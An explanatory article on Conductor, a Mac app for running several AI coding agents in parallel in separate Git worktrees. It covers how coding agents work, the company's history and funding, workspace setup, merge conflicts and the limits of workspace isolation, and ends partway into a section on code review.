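# Conductor, the app for running Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents in parallel

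## What coding agents are and what Conductor does with them

Conductor is a Mac app with which one person runs several AI coding agents at the same time, each in its own copy of a software project. Charlie Holtz and Jackson de Campos, whom the start-up accelerator Y Combinator lists as the founders, released it in July 2025. A cloud service and an iPhone app have since joined the Mac version. Meta now owns the company, which it bought for its Superintelligence Labs, as Dina (2026), in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*, reported, and Conductor (2026) tells users in its release notes that the app is not shutting down. (It is unrelated to the older Conductor, a workflow engine from Netflix and the subject of InfoQ's *Netflix Conductor, an Orchestration Engine for Microservices* (2016).)

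Conductor runs coding agents made by others. Its *Introduction* lists four: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor's agent, and OpenCode. Conductor runs them as their makers ship them, and users bring their own subscriptions and access keys, according to its home page. Most of the programming done in Conductor would therefore happen in much the same way without it, so it helps to look first at what one agent does alone.

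### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a task described in words by reading a codebase (the files of code that make up a piece of software), editing files and running commands. A chatbot can also write code, but its user has to paste the code into the right file, run the program and copy any error message back into the chat, steps that an agent does itself. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, for example, a user asks for a like button, and Claude reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result.

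Tests are small programs that check whether other parts of the software behave as they should. They are important here because the agent can use them to check its work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into steps. Claude runs the tests to find out which ones fail, reads the error output, searches for the files that seem responsible, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, Claude starts another round from the new error message. Anthropic calls the phases gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and says they blend together. A question about the code may need only the context-gathering phase.

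A language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file on its own. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers build an agent from one. An ordinary program sends the model a prompt, a long piece of text that contains instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back. It repeats this until the model replies without requesting a tool, then passes that reply to the user and ends the turn.

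The program that does this work around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools, applies the permissions and keeps the loop going. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's agent and OpenCode are all harnesses. (OpenAI uses the name Codex for a family of products, but Bolin explains that they all use the same harness.) Many programmers use Claude Code and Codex in a terminal, a window where they type commands and read text output.

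Several features of this loop turn out to matter once a person wants more than one agent.

An agent's turn can be long. Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and for most of that time the user has nothing to do. The obvious way to use that time is to start a second agent on another task.

The agent may also stop partway and wait for a person. In manual mode, Claude Code requires the user's approval for every file edit and command. In automatic mode, now the default for terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the user gets fewer questions. Even then, the turn ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. That judgment can be wrong, so somebody has to come back and check.

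The prompt grows with every tool call, and each model has a limit, its context window, on how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation nears that limit, both harnesses replace it with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may get lost. This is a reason to start a new session for a new task instead of adding the task to an old one. But a new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of other sessions, so by default an agent isn't told what another agent on the same project is doing.

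### Repositories, branches and pull requests

Programmers had a way of letting several people change the same software long before there were agents, and Conductor borrows nearly all of it.

A repository holds a project's files and their recorded history. The Open Mobile Alliance, an industry standards body, suggests picturing it as the project's folder, which is close enough. A program called Git records the history, and many teams store a shared copy of the repository on the website GitHub. A branch is a separate line of changes within the repository. The University of Victoria Libraries describe it as a parallel version where you can work freely without disturbing the "live" one.

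For example, an online shop's main branch holds the code that customers are using. A developer who wants to add gift cards makes a new branch, changes some files there and saves the changes as commits, which are snapshots with short descriptions. The shop keeps running as before because the main branch hasn't changed. To review the work, the developer looks at the diff, a line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes. The diff for gift cards might show forty new lines and six deleted ones across three files, which is much less to read than the full files.

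When the branch seems ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Colleagues read the diff and leave comments, and automatic tests run on the proposed version. If all goes well, someone merges the pull request, and Git applies the branch's changes to the main branch or another branch named in the request. GitHub calls this target the base branch. If two branches have changed the same lines of the same file, Git cannot merge them alone. This is a merge conflict, and a person must choose one version or combine them, according to the glossary of the Dr. Eberle Zentrum, a teaching centre at the University of Tübingen.

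A coding agent can use Git without special tools. Claude Code, for example, can run any command its user could run in a terminal, including Git commands, so it can create a branch, edit files on it and commit the changes.

### Two agents in one folder

Suppose the shop's developer starts two agents in the same folder, one to add gift cards and the other to fix a rounding error in the sales tax. Both need to edit the file for the checkout page. The tax agent reads the file, and then the gift-card agent saves its changes. When the tax agent saves its own version, based on what it read earlier, it overwrites the gift-card code.

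Claude Code partly protects against this by adding a note to the conversation when a file that Claude read earlier has changed on disk. The note helps with the lost lines but does little about the other problems. The tax agent runs the tests while the gift-card code is half written, gets a failure it did not cause, and may well try to fix it. Both jobs also end up mixed together in a single diff, so a developer who wants to merge the tax fix today and think about gift cards for another week has to separate the two by hand. Conductor's *Run parallel Claude Codes with worktrees and a UI* describes both the overwriting and the mixed changes.

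Making two branches doesn't help if the agents still share one folder, and can even make things worse, because an ordinary project folder shows only one branch at a time. Each Claude Code session is tied to a folder, so if the tax agent switches branches, the gift-card agent continues its existing conversation but sees the new branch's files.

The other difficulty is that the developer has to keep track of the agents. In six terminal windows of scrolling text, one agent may have finished ten minutes ago, another may have been waiting nearly as long for permission to run a command, and a third may have misunderstood the task at the start and been working on the wrong thing ever since. The developer has to click through the windows and read them to find out which is which. Conductor makes the same complaint about terminal tabs, that developers cannot quickly tell which folder, branch or task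 each session belongs to.

In their launch post, *Run a bunch of Claude Codes in parallel*, Holtz and de Campos recall that they began doing most of their development through Claude Code in June 2025 and immediately wanted more of it. They made three complete copies of their repository in separate folders and ran Claude in each. It felt, they write, like "driving a Subaru with a jet engine strapped on." Few people worked like this at the time. In Conductor's announcement of its sale to Meta, Holtz recalls that even writing most of one's code with agents "felt crazy back then."

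The three folders solved the first problem, because agents in separate copies cannot overwrite each other's files. That left the chores of preparing each copy so that the software would run in it and remembering what was going on in each one. The founders don't spell this out (their post says only that the tooling was "tedious"), but these are the chores Conductor takes over.

Although the company is selling a solution, its claim that parallel agents collide when they share a folder can largely be trusted. Anthropic, which has no stake in Conductor, also tells people who run Claude sessions in parallel to put them in separate folders. The claim that developers lose track of their terminals is plausible, but the only support for it here is the founders' own experience and the company's marketing.

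### What Conductor adds

Conductor gives each task a workspace with a separate copy of the code (called a worktree in Git) and its own branch, chats, terminal and diff. The developer of the shop would open one workspace for gift cards and another for the tax error, type each request into its own chat, and watch both from a single window that lists every workspace. When an agent reports that it is done, the developer follows the remaining steps in Conductor's *Workflow* from the same window: run the software to check the change, read the diff, send comments back to the agent, open a pull request, wait for the automatic checks, merge, and archive the workspace. The developer can complete these steps for the tax fix on Monday while the gift cards are still in progress. An app like this, for starting several agents, watching them and reviewing their work, is called an orchestrator.

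Claude Code can now create worktrees by itself, as Conductor acknowledges on its website. The company recommends that route to people who are comfortable managing the setup, diffs and cleanup themselves, and presents its app as the layer above. A skilled user could reproduce most of this workflow with a terminal, Git and the GitHub website, but the app saves them from doing it by hand.

Separate copies keep agents from interfering with each other while they work, but they don't prevent merge conflicts later. If the gift-card branch and the tax branch both rewrite the same lines of the checkout page, for example, they will conflict when merged. Conductor suggests asking an agent to help resolve the conflict, then running the tests and reading the diff again. To avoid conflicts, the company advises against giving two agents the same broad rewrite that touches many files. The user, like a manager,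 has to divide the job into pieces that can proceed without waiting on each other.

Some jobs don't suit separate workspaces. If one agent is writing a feature while another reviews it, both need the latest version of the same files. Conductor's *Parallel agents* recommends putting them in one workspace, although this again lets them edit the same files. Separate workspaces keep work tidy, but they don't restrict what an agent can reach on the computer. Conductor's documentation cautions that on the Mac, agents and their commands still run with the user's own permissions, so a misbehaving agent could get into the user's other files.

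Developers disagree about whether agents should run on laptops or on rented machines in the cloud, and about how much of the agents' code a person still needs to read. It is also unclear whether running many agents at once produces more finished software or mostly more branches waiting for review. Another open question is whether an independent app like Conductor can last when the companies that make the agents can build the same conveniences into their own tools, as Anthropic did with worktrees.

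## From the Melty code editor to a $22 million funding round

Conductor was the company's third product. Holtz and de Campos started in the summer of 2024 with a code editor named Melty, switched within months to a chat app named Chorus, and built Conductor in 2025 for their own work on Chorus. Investors put $22 million into the company in March 2026.

### The founders and a late application

The two met at Brown University, where they played ultimate frisbee on the same team. Holtz studied cognitive neuroscience, wrote trading software at the hedge fund Point72 and then led growth at Replicate, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to Y Combinator's *Conductor* page. De Campos built machine-learning infrastructure at Netflix, including the part that picks the artwork each subscriber sees for a show. (The job advert Conductor's *Product Engineer* has Holtz leaving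 Point72 to start the company, but the other accounts put Replicate in between.)

Before they had a company, they made Shindig, a deliberately awkward service for organising parties by typing commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, wrote a new web page for every party. Holtz says Shindig was one of their first experiences of coding with AI.

In *Code Generation*, an autumn 2024 interview for Cloudflare's video channel, Dennis and Holtz describe how they got into Y Combinator. They missed the extended deadline but finished the application the next day as an exercise, and Holtz went to Yosemite for a weekend without internet. When he returned, he found an invitation to an interview two days later. Y Combinator accepted them into its summer 2024 batch, and Holtz thinks they were the last company their partner there, Aaron Epstein, accepted. They quit their jobs on a Monday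 and were at the batch's retreat that Thursday.

They had not decided what to build. *Solving Real Friction*, a summary of a 2026 interview with the founders, counts twelve ideas during the programme, beginning with an AI that would book tennis courts by controlling a web browser. Their friends hated the prototypes. Epstein advised the founders to make something they wanted themselves, which was better programming tools.

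### An editor that saved every message

Melty came out on 2 September 2024, after 28 days of work. It was an open-source fork (a modified copy) of VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, so users could keep their settings and extensions. In their launch post, the founders complained about copying code out of chats, juggling ten chats for a single task, and committing buggy code that caused trouble later. With Melty, a programmer described a change in a chat, and the editor changed the necessary files and wrote the commits. The founders said Melty was already writing about half of its own code, but they didn't explain how they measured this.

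Melty used Git in an unusual way. In the editor's later form, every chat message was also a commit. If a programmer asked for a search box and then for filters, and the filters broke the page, clicking the earlier message restored both the files and the conversation to the point when only the search box existed. Melty also committed edits the programmer made by hand, so the programmer didn't have to explain them to the model. Conductor added checkpoints, a closely related feature, in November 2025.

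Melty began as an extension to VS Code and became the fork about two weeks later. In the fork, opening Melty covered the whole screen and hid the code. Holtz called this "engineering manager mode", in which a person thinks about architecture and design and the code is only a small part of the job. The founders then decided that an app for managers didn't have to be part of an editor, and they rebuilt version 0.2 from scratch as a separate Mac app to use alongside one.

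Melty had 5,408 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks by users) in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. By then, its public code had not changed since 14 November 2024. At the top of the repository, the founders had left their promise to release version 0.2 to people on a waitlist within days or weeks.

When Dennis asked Holtz what he had used to build a face-recognising doorman for his apartment, Holtz named Melty but admitted to using Cursor, a rival editor, a lot as well. Asked what might stop the project over the next twenty years, he said the most likely bad outcome was "that we give up."

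### Chorus, and a tool for building it

They seem to have renamed Melty before giving up on it. The Chorus changelog lists version 0.2.17 on 11 December 2024, a "Multichat experiment" on 20 December and "Renamed to Chorus" on 24 December. The numbering continues from Melty's promised 0.2, which suggests that Chorus began as the same program.

Chorus sends one question to many language models and shows their answers in the same chat. This also had a forerunner in Melty, where Holtz had been experimenting with sending requests to several models while the user was still typing. Congdon (2025), who had used Chorus for six or seven months, writes in *Chorus is Good Software* that its speed made the ChatGPT and Claude apps for the Mac feel sluggish.

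The founders did not go directly from Melty to Conductor, and no single reason accounts for the move. The most convincing reason is that the models of 2024 were not ready. According to *Solving Real Friction*, early attempts at something like Conductor failed because the models needed too much help and had only begun to use tools. An app for managing agents isn't much use if every agent needs constant attention. That source is a second-hand summary, but the timing supports it. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and within months the founders were building the kind of app that hadn't worked the year before.

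In his conference talk *Orchestras, not Factories*, Holtz (2026) says that he and de Campos used Claude Code heavily from that February, while they were still working on Chorus. They first copied their repository by hand (five copies by this account, not three), then discovered worktrees and gradually built an internal tool to handle it all. According to *Solving Real Friction*, Holtz made the prototype in days, and the release came three weeks after the first code. De Campos's first reaction was that it was not at all what he had wanted, but really impressive. By December 2025, Conductor appeared to be the company's main focus, as Congdon noted when the company made Chorus open source.

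### The launch and a year of releases

The founders presented Conductor on the forum Hacker News on 17 July 2025, and some of the first replies were hostile. In Hacker News' *Show HN* (2025) thread, one commenter objected that the app required full read and write access to every repository in a user's GitHub account, including settings, and had no privacy policy. Another wanted a simple way to manage worktrees for a project already on the computer, but found that Conductor had to download a new copy from GitHub.

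Conductor then published two release notes that answer the complaints almost word for word: "Fine-grained GitHub permissions" on 22 July and "Local Repositories + Agents" on 29 July, twelve days after the thread began. The company may have planned these changes anyway.

| Date | Version | What the release notes introduce |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 0.0.16 | Terminal improvements, the first listed release |
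| 2 August 2025 | 0.3.0 | A view of the Git diff |
| 31 October 2025 | 0.18.0 | Codex |
| 5 November 2025 | 0.19.0 | Checkpoints |
| 8 June 2026 | 0.63.0 | Cursor's agent |
| 23 June 2026 | 0.69.0 | OpenCode |
| 30 July 2026 | 0.78.0 | Conductor Cloud, the hosted version |

The list opens with the terminal. In Mastra's 2026 interview *Multiplayer Coding Agents in the Cloud*, Holtz recalls that he really didn't want one in the app because he thought terminals were not the future. The app still had it a year later, and he concedes that it has remained useful.

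For its first three and a half months, Conductor was mainly an app for Claude Code. Codex was the first rival agent to get its own release. Plan mode, in which an agent proposes a plan for approval before it edits anything, reached Conductor in August 2025, but Codex support for it doesn't appear in the notes until March 2026. Codex checkpoints also came that month, more than four months after checkpoints first appeared. Conductor's developers have to repeat much of the same work for each agent they support, including Cursor's agent and OpenCode, which arrived fifteen days apart.

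The changelog has 186 entries from 18 July 2025 to 30 July 2026, or about one every two days. The busiest month was December 2025 with 26, three of them on the same day. April 2026 had six, and each of the next three months had ten or eleven. That is a very fast pace for a company whose careers page names seven people, including the founders. The count somewhat overstates the pace, since about twenty entries are titled only "Bug Fixes" or a close variant, and a new model gets an entry just as a major feature does.

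The speed also caused problems. Holtz says in his conference talk the team had to rewrite the whole app a couple of times because it had not been careful enough about which parts of the code needed strict human review.

### The Series A

On 30 March 2026 Conductor (2026) announced that it had raised $22 million from Spark Capital and Matrix. This was its Series A, which is usually a start-up's first large investment from venture-capital firms after a smaller seed round. Ilya Sukhar of Matrix, who had also led the seed round, joined the board, and Nabeel Hyatt invested for Spark. Y Combinator and the founders of Notion and Linear, which make software for organising work, also invested.

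The company's careers page gives a larger figure, $24 million. Its wording suggests that this is everything the company had raised up to then, which would leave about $2 million, allowing for rounding, for the seed round and any other early money. Conductor does not break the total down.

The announcement does not give a valuation, so one can't calculate what share of the company the investors bought. The founders did not give a budget or say how they would spend the money. They said the first version ran small teams of agents on their own MacBooks, and they wanted the next to manage "huge AI organizations" from anywhere, including a phone or a customer's private cloud. That plan would probably require spending on engineers and rented computers, and the company was advertising engineering jobs at $175,000 to $300,000 a year.

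### How many people use it

Conductor's claims about its users come from different dates and measure different things.

The founders' most striking claim, in the funding announcement, is "enormous user growth (10x since January)". Tenfold growth between the start of January and the end of March means the number of users more than doubled each month on average. This is believable for a free app in a new category, but the founders give neither the starting number nor the final one, so Conductor could have grown from 500 users to 5,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

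Only the March version of "10x since January" covers a clear period. The careers page repeats the phrase but has no date and doesn't specify that it means users. *Solving Real Friction* repeats it alongside the news of Conductor Cloud, which came out at the end of July, when the same tenfold growth would cover seven months instead of three.

By August 2026 the company was claiming more than 100,000 "builders", according to AI Engineer's *Conductor* profile, and Conductor's home page says "Trusted by 100k+ builders". Conductor doesn't define "builder", which might mean everyone who ever downloaded the app, everyone with an account, or only the people who used it in the past month. These counts could be very different. Downloads and GitHub stars can accumulate even if people don't keep using a product. Melty, for example, had more than 5,000 stars months after its founders had stopped changing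 the code.

In a job advert a few months after the launch, the company also listed engineers at Linear, Vercel, Notion, Stripe and Y Combinator among its users. In its March announcement, it said that "dozens of engineers" used the app at each of twelve companies, including Google, Amazon, Spotify, Datadog and Meta, which bought Conductor about seven months later. It also said that start-ups from Y Combinator were writing all of their code in the app.

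Those names are good evidence that Conductor had spread beyond hobbyists, but weaker evidence that the companies themselves had adopted it. A few dozen engineers would be a tiny fraction of the many thousands at Google, and an engineer can try a free app without the employer choosing it. Some of the names also belong to people with a stake in the company, since Y Combinator and the founders of Linear and Notion invested in it.

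None of these figures measures revenue. In their launch text, which Y Combinator still carries, the founders tell users that the app is free and works with their existing Claude Code login. A user who pays Anthropic for Claude and runs it all day in Conductor therefore counts towards Conductor's growth but may pay Conductor nothing. In June 2026, a commenter on Hacker News called Conductor "a fantastic tool" but asked how the company could know that customers would pay when it wasn't charging them. Another replied that people do pay for a good layer around coding models, and pointed to Cursor. That is a reasonable argument that a market exists, but Cursor's sales can't show how many of Conductor's 100,000 builders would have paid for Conductor.

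## How Conductor gives each agent its own copy of the code

All of Conductor's users work in workspaces. On the Mac, a workspace is a Git worktree plus the setup needed to run the code in it. This section starts with Git because it determines what Conductor can and can't keep separate.

### One history in several folders

A repository on a developer's computer consists of the files the developer edits and a hidden folder named `.git`, which holds the commits and the list of branches. Git can attach more sets of files to the same `.git` folder, and each set is called a worktree. The original set is the main worktree, and the others are linked worktrees (Git, 2025).

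Take the online shop again, and suppose its developer now has three tasks: add gift cards, fix the rounding of the sales tax, and add a search box. The code is in a folder called `shop`, which has the main branch checked out (its files are the ones on that branch). These commands make a folder for each task:

```
cd shop
git pull
git worktree add ../gift-cards
git worktree add ../tax-fix
git worktree add ../search-box
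```

The first line moves into the shop's folder and the second gets the latest commits from GitHub. Each of the other three creates a folder next to `shop` and a branch named after the new folder, then fills the folder with the files from the latest commit on main. The developer now has four folders that share one history.

In the new `tax-fix` folder, `.git` is a small text file that points to the worktree's own subfolder inside the original `.git` folder. Git uses that subfolder for the few things that differ between worktrees, mainly which branch the worktree is on and which changes will go into the next commit. The worktrees share nearly everything else, so when the tax agent commits its fix, the gift-card agent can look up that commit at once, although the files in `gift-cards` stay as they were.

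The founders' first method was to make several complete copies, or clones, of the repository. A clone of a repository on the same computer need not take up much more room than a worktree, because Git lets both copies use the same data on disk where possible. The more important difference is that each clone has its own history and branches. A commit in one clone doesn't appear in the other until somebody transfers it, and both can have a branch called `tax-fix` with different contents.

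Worktrees avoid this because Git normally lets only one of them have a given branch checked out. The rule can be inconvenient, since a developer who has the tax branch open in a workspace can't also open it in the main folder, and has to make a new branch from it or switch the workspace to something else first, as Conductor's *Git worktrees* explains. But without the rule, two folders could be on the same branch. If an agent then committed in one, the files in the other would be out of date, and the next commit there could undo the first agent's work.

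Sharing one repository has risks. All the worktrees use the same stash, where Git stores unfinished changes, so an agent that takes the top item off the stash in `tax-fix` may get another agent's unfinished work on gift cards. The Git manual also still describes having several checkouts as "experimental". That looks overcautious for an ordinary repository, since both Anthropic and Conductor recommend working this way.

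### Creating a workspace

The shop can't run in any of the three new folders yet, because a new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. Developers keep some files out of Git by listing them in a file called `.gitignore`, commonly including `.env`, which often holds passwords and access keys. They also leave out the packages (code by other people that the shop depends on), since anyone can download those again. With plain Git, the developer has to copy the missing files and install the packages in every folder, but Conductor handles this for them.

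The user adds a repository once. It can be a folder already on the Mac, a project on GitHub, or a new repository that Conductor creates. The user then opens a new workspace for each task, and can start it from an existing branch, a pull request, or an issue (a written bug report or request) on GitHub or in Linear, according to Conductor's *Your first workspace*.

Conductor then fetches the latest commits from GitHub and makes a new branch from the project's base branch, so the workspace starts up to date even if the developer's own folder is weeks behind, as Conductor's *Isolated workspaces* describes. Workspaces did occasionally start from an old commit, and the November 2025 release notes include a fix for this (Conductor, 2025).

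The new folder usually goes under `conductor/workspaces` in the user's home folder and is named after a city. Conductor's *FAQ* explains that cities are easy to remember and that agents and other programs need a folder name that doesn't change. When the first chat begins, Conductor instructs the agent to rename the branch to match the task, so the tax fix might be in a folder called `warsaw` on a branch called `round-sales-tax`.

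Next, Conductor copies some of the ignored files, by default those whose names begin with `.env`. A project that needs others, such as security certificates, can list them in a file named `.worktreeinclude` or in Conductor's settings. Conductor's *Files to copy* warns that a custom list replaces the default instead of adding to it, so a developer who lists only the certificates gets workspaces without the passwords in `.env`. Conductor also skips any file that Git neither tracks nor ignores, such as a new page the developer has written but not yet committed.

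Conductor then runs the setup script, a list of commands, in the new folder. The example in Conductor's *Setup script reference* installs the packages, copies `.env` from the main folder and builds the app. A script can instead link to the main folder's `.env`, so that changing a password there updates every workspace at once. Copies would keep the old password.

Conductor also gives each workspace a set of environment variables, which are named values that programs can read. They include the locations of the workspace and the main folder, and `CONDUCTOR_PORT`, the first of ten port numbers reserved for that workspace. A port number tells the computer which program a network connection is for. If the shop's test server always uses port 3000, a second copy can't start while the first is running. The reserved ports let both run, but only if the shop's code reads `CONDUCTOR_PORT` instead of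 always using 3000.

Once the workspace is ready, the user chooses an agent and gives it a task. Conductor now offers six harnesses, the four described earlier plus Meta's Muse Code and Google's Antigravity. It adds its own instructions to the agent's prompt, explaining that the agent is running inside Conductor and what a workspace is. Conductor's *Run multiple Claude Code sessions in parallel* recommends a narrow request that names the expected result, any constraints, and a command the agent can run to check its work. Notes for another agent can go in a folder called `.context`, which stays out of Git.

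A team can save its scripts in a settings file in the repository so that every member gets the same setup. Conductor's *Configure your project* suggests having an agent inspect the project and write this file, then reviewing it before committing.

The best case for this design is that, after the one-off work of getting the settings right, starting a task takes only a keyboard shortcut and a wait for the setup script. A developer can then give an agent a small bug that would otherwise wait for months, or have two agents build the same feature in different ways and discard one version. The work also stays in ordinary Git branches that any editor or terminal can open. Claude Code reads `.worktreeinclude` files too, so a team that switches to Anthropic's own worktree feature can keep using the same file.

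Conductor's description of worktrees matches Git's manual, so it is probably accurate. The company offers no measurements of how much time the preparation saves, which probably depends on the project. A simple website with no passwords or packages gains little over the five commands above, while a large app with many installation steps could gain a lot.

### Running several copies of the software

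To try out a change, the developer clicks a Run button, which starts a command defined by the project. These commands are now called actions, but were called run scripts in Conductor's older documentation. The shop might have one action that starts the website and another that reruns the tests whenever a file changes. Actions run inside the workspace and can use its ports, so the developer can open the gift-card version and the tax version in two browser tabs and compare them.

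Some projects can't run twice at once, perhaps because they need a particular port. For these, Conductor has a nonconcurrent mode, in which starting an action first stops any other action. Conductor's *Scripts* explains that the Stop button sends a signal to the group of processes the action started and forces them to quit after five seconds. But a program that has moved itself into a different group can survive and keep its port busy, so the next copy may not start.

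Spotlight testing is for software that runs only from its original folder or starts too slowly to run a copy in every workspace. The developer starts the app once in the main folder and clicks the Spotlight button in the workspace they want to test. Conductor takes a checkpoint, a snapshot of the workspace's files, and checks it out in the main folder, where the running app can pick up the changes. It repeats this whenever the workspace's files change. Choosing another workspace swaps in its files, and turning Spotlight off restores the main folder to its earlier state.

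Files move only from the workspace to the main folder. If the developer corrects a typo in the main folder, the correction doesn't reach the workspace, so Conductor's *Spotlight testing* advises making all edits in the workspace. Only tracked files move, so if the gift-card agent has installed a new package in its workspace, the app in the main folder may fail until someone installs the package there too.

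Spotlight also loses part of the benefit of worktrees, because only one version of the app can run in the main folder at a time, though agents can keep editing in parallel. Spotlight is more useful to the person than to the agent, since an agent normally runs its tests in its own workspace. If the app can't start there, the agent has to rely on smaller tests that still work.

### Very large repositories, and several at once

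Some companies keep many projects in a single repository, called a monorepo. By default, a workspace contains all of them, so an agent searching for `settings.js` may find several files with that name and edit the wrong one. Users can choose which folders appear in the workspace, and Conductor hides the rest with a Git feature called sparse checkout, according to Conductor's *Work in monorepos*. This keeps the agent focused, but it can still read the hidden files with a Git command because they remain in the shared history.

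If a repository contains other repositories, called submodules, Conductor recommends downloading them with a command in the setup script. But Git's documentation describes worktree support for submodules as incomplete and recommends against having several checkouts of a repository that contains them. Conductor's advice doesn't mention this warning, so a team with submodules may want to test a couple of workspaces before relying on many.

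The opposite arrangement, one product spread over several repositories, is also common. The shop might keep its website in one and its payment server in another. The developer can create a workspace for each, type `/add-dir` in the first and select the second. The agent can then read and edit both, as Conductor's *Linking multiple directories* explains. Each repository still has its own branch, so the developer has to merge two pull requests, in an order that doesn't break the shop between merges.

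### What happens at merging

Suppose the three agents are now at work in the shop. The search agent adds a new file, `search.js`. The other two both need to change the same line of `checkout.js`, which calculates what the customer pays:

```
total = subtotal + subtotal * taxRate
```

The tax agent rounds the tax to the nearest cent, and the gift-card agent subtracts the value of the card. Because they work in separate folders, neither agent sees the other's edit. If a test fails for the tax agent, the gift-card edit can't be the cause. The tax agent's diff also shows only the tax fix.

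Each agent commits its work on its own branch. The developer goes back to the `shop` folder and merges the branches one by one:

```
git merge search-box
git merge tax-fix
git merge gift-cards
```

The search box merges without trouble because nobody else has touched its file. So does the tax fix, since the line in `checkout.js` on the main branch is still the old one. The third merge stops with a merge conflict. Git compares the two branches with the last version they had in common and takes any change that only one side has made. Where both have changed the same part, Git puts both versions in the file:

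```
<<<<<<< HEAD
total = subtotal + roundToCent(subtotal * taxRate)
=======
total = subtotal + subtotal * taxRate - giftCard
>>>>>>> gift-cards
```

The upper line comes from the main branch, which now includes the tax fix, and the lower one comes from the gift-card branch. Keeping only the upper line means that gift cards don't reduce the price. Keeping only the lower one brings back the rounding error. The developer, or an agent, has to write a line that does both:

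```
total = subtotal + roundToCent(subtotal * taxRate) - giftCard
```

After saving and committing this, the developer can delete each finished folder with `git worktree remove`. Git won't delete a folder that has uncommitted changes unless the developer forces it. In Conductor, the developer would usually merge through pull requests on GitHub, but the same two branches would conflict there too.

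Worktrees therefore delay the problem until the merge. That's still an improvement, because both versions survive and Git shows where they conflict. In a shared folder, the problem might go unnoticed until a customer reported that the gift card didn't work.

However, Git can only find conflicts in the text. Suppose the tax agent also changes the tax rate in `settings.js` from 0.08 to 8, to store it as a percentage, and adjusts the checkout page to match. Meanwhile, the search agent writes a results page that shows prices with tax and still expects 0.08. The two agents have edited different files, so Git merges their changes without reporting a conflict. A $50 lamp that should cost $54 with tax now appears in the search results at $450.

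*Parallel subagents*, a set of slides from a UT Austin course, gives a test for this kind of problem. The developer lists the files that each task reads and writes. Two tasks are independent only if neither writes a file that the other reads or writes. The search box and the tax fix fail the test because one reads `settings.js` and the other writes it. The test is useful but hard to apply in advance, since the developer has to guess which files an agent will read. Tasks that use separate files can still conflict if they depend on the same changing assumption, so the slides also recommend rerunning the tests for the whole system after each batch of merges.

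The same slides discuss an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Each agent had its own container, a closed-off environment for running software, and its own clone, which is more separation than a worktree provides. When the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all ran into the same bug, and their fixes overlapped. Better isolation would not have helped, because they were all doing the same task. The extra agents became useful only after Anthropic divided the job so that different agents looked at different failures.

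### One workspace or several

Conductor recommends separate workspaces mainly when the results should merge separately. Ten unrelated bug reports should get ten workspaces, so that the developer can merge seven fixes and discard three. A risky experiment should also get its own workspace. Conductor recommends that agents share a workspace when a new feature needs changes to both the web page and the server behind it, and neither half works alone. An agent that repairs tests after another agent has changed the code should also work in the same workspace as that agent.

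The advice is less clear for comparing two approaches. Conductor lists this among the uses for a single workspace, but also says to start with several workspaces if the branches may diverge. This probably means that two agents can propose plans in the same workspace, but need separate ones if each will write a finished version of the code.

By this rule the gift cards and the tax fix belong in separate workspaces, because the shop can release either without the other. They still conflicted because both changed the same line, so a developer also has to consider whether two tasks will overlap in the code. A one-line conflict hardly matters, since fixing it takes a minute. If both tasks were going to rewrite most of the checkout page, it would probably be faster to finish one, merge it, and start the other from the new version.

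### Databases, disk space and repeated installs

A worktree separates only files, and most software also uses other things, of which the database is probably the most troublesome. The shop's `.env` file probably contains the address of the developer's test database, and Conductor copies that file to every workspace by default, so all three agents may be using the same database. If the gift-card agent deletes the test orders to start clean, the tax agent's tests may fail for a reason it can't find in its own code.

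The setup script can solve this by creating a separate database for each workspace, and an archive script can delete it when the task is over, but the team has to write both scripts. Nonconcurrent mode is a weaker remedy because it stops two actions from using the database at the same time but doesn't undo the first action's changes or control commands that an agent runs by itself.

Disk space can also become a problem. The worktrees share one history, but each has its own project files, packages and build output. If the shop's files take up 200 megabytes and its packages a gigabyte, five workspaces need about six gigabytes. The setup script also has to install and build everything five times. Linking all the workspaces to one set of packages would save space and time, but if one agent upgraded a package, the others would get the upgrade too. Conductor acknowledges that running a complete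 copy of a complex app for each workspace can use too much processing power, memory, disk or battery, and offers Spotlight and its cloud service as alternatives.

### What an agent can reach on the Mac

Conductor's documentation describes a workspace as "development isolation, not a security boundary". An agent working on gift cards starts in the gift-card folder, but it has the user-level permissions described in Conductor's *Security and permissions*, so it can also open the other workspaces, the user's other projects, and any passwords saved in ordinary files.

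This matters even when an agent isn't malicious. Until December 2025, Conductor kept its workspaces inside the repository's folder. It then moved them elsewhere for newly added repositories, and said this was partly to help prevent agents from "getting confused about where to edit files." Presumably some agents had been editing the wrong copy.

Some tool calls, such as running a command or changing a file, may require the user's approval. macOS also shows a permission prompt when an agent or a command tries to open certain protected folders, such as Downloads or Desktop. The prompt may name Conductor, because Conductor started the process, so a user running five agents may not know which one triggered it. Conductor advises approving only what the task should need.

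The FAQ is blunter and says that agents run "directly on your system without sandboxing", meaning without a restricted environment. It adds that most users have no problems, though the company provides no figures for this, and suggests a separate computer or a virtual machine for anyone who wants to be extra safe. The claim may well be true, but a user can go a year without trouble and still lose a great deal to one bad command, and when several agents work at once, nobody is watching most of the commands. A cautious developer would at least keep the passwords for the live shop out of the `.env` file that Conductor copies into every workspace.

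## How changes are reviewed, and how much of the code people should read

Developers have to judge an agent's work mainly by its result, because nobody watches most of the commands it runs. Conductor has gradually built a full set of review tools, although its founders expect people to read less and less code.

### One change, from the agent to the main branch

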